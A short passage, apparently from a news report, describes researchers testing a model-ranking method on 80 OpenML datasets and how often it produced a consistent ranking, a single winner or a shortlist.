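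The researchers tried this on 80 datasets from OpenML, a public collection of machine-learning tests. They found a consistent ranking on 40 and a single winner on another 21. On 18 of the remaining 19, they narrowed the choice to a shortlist from which users could pick according to their priorities.
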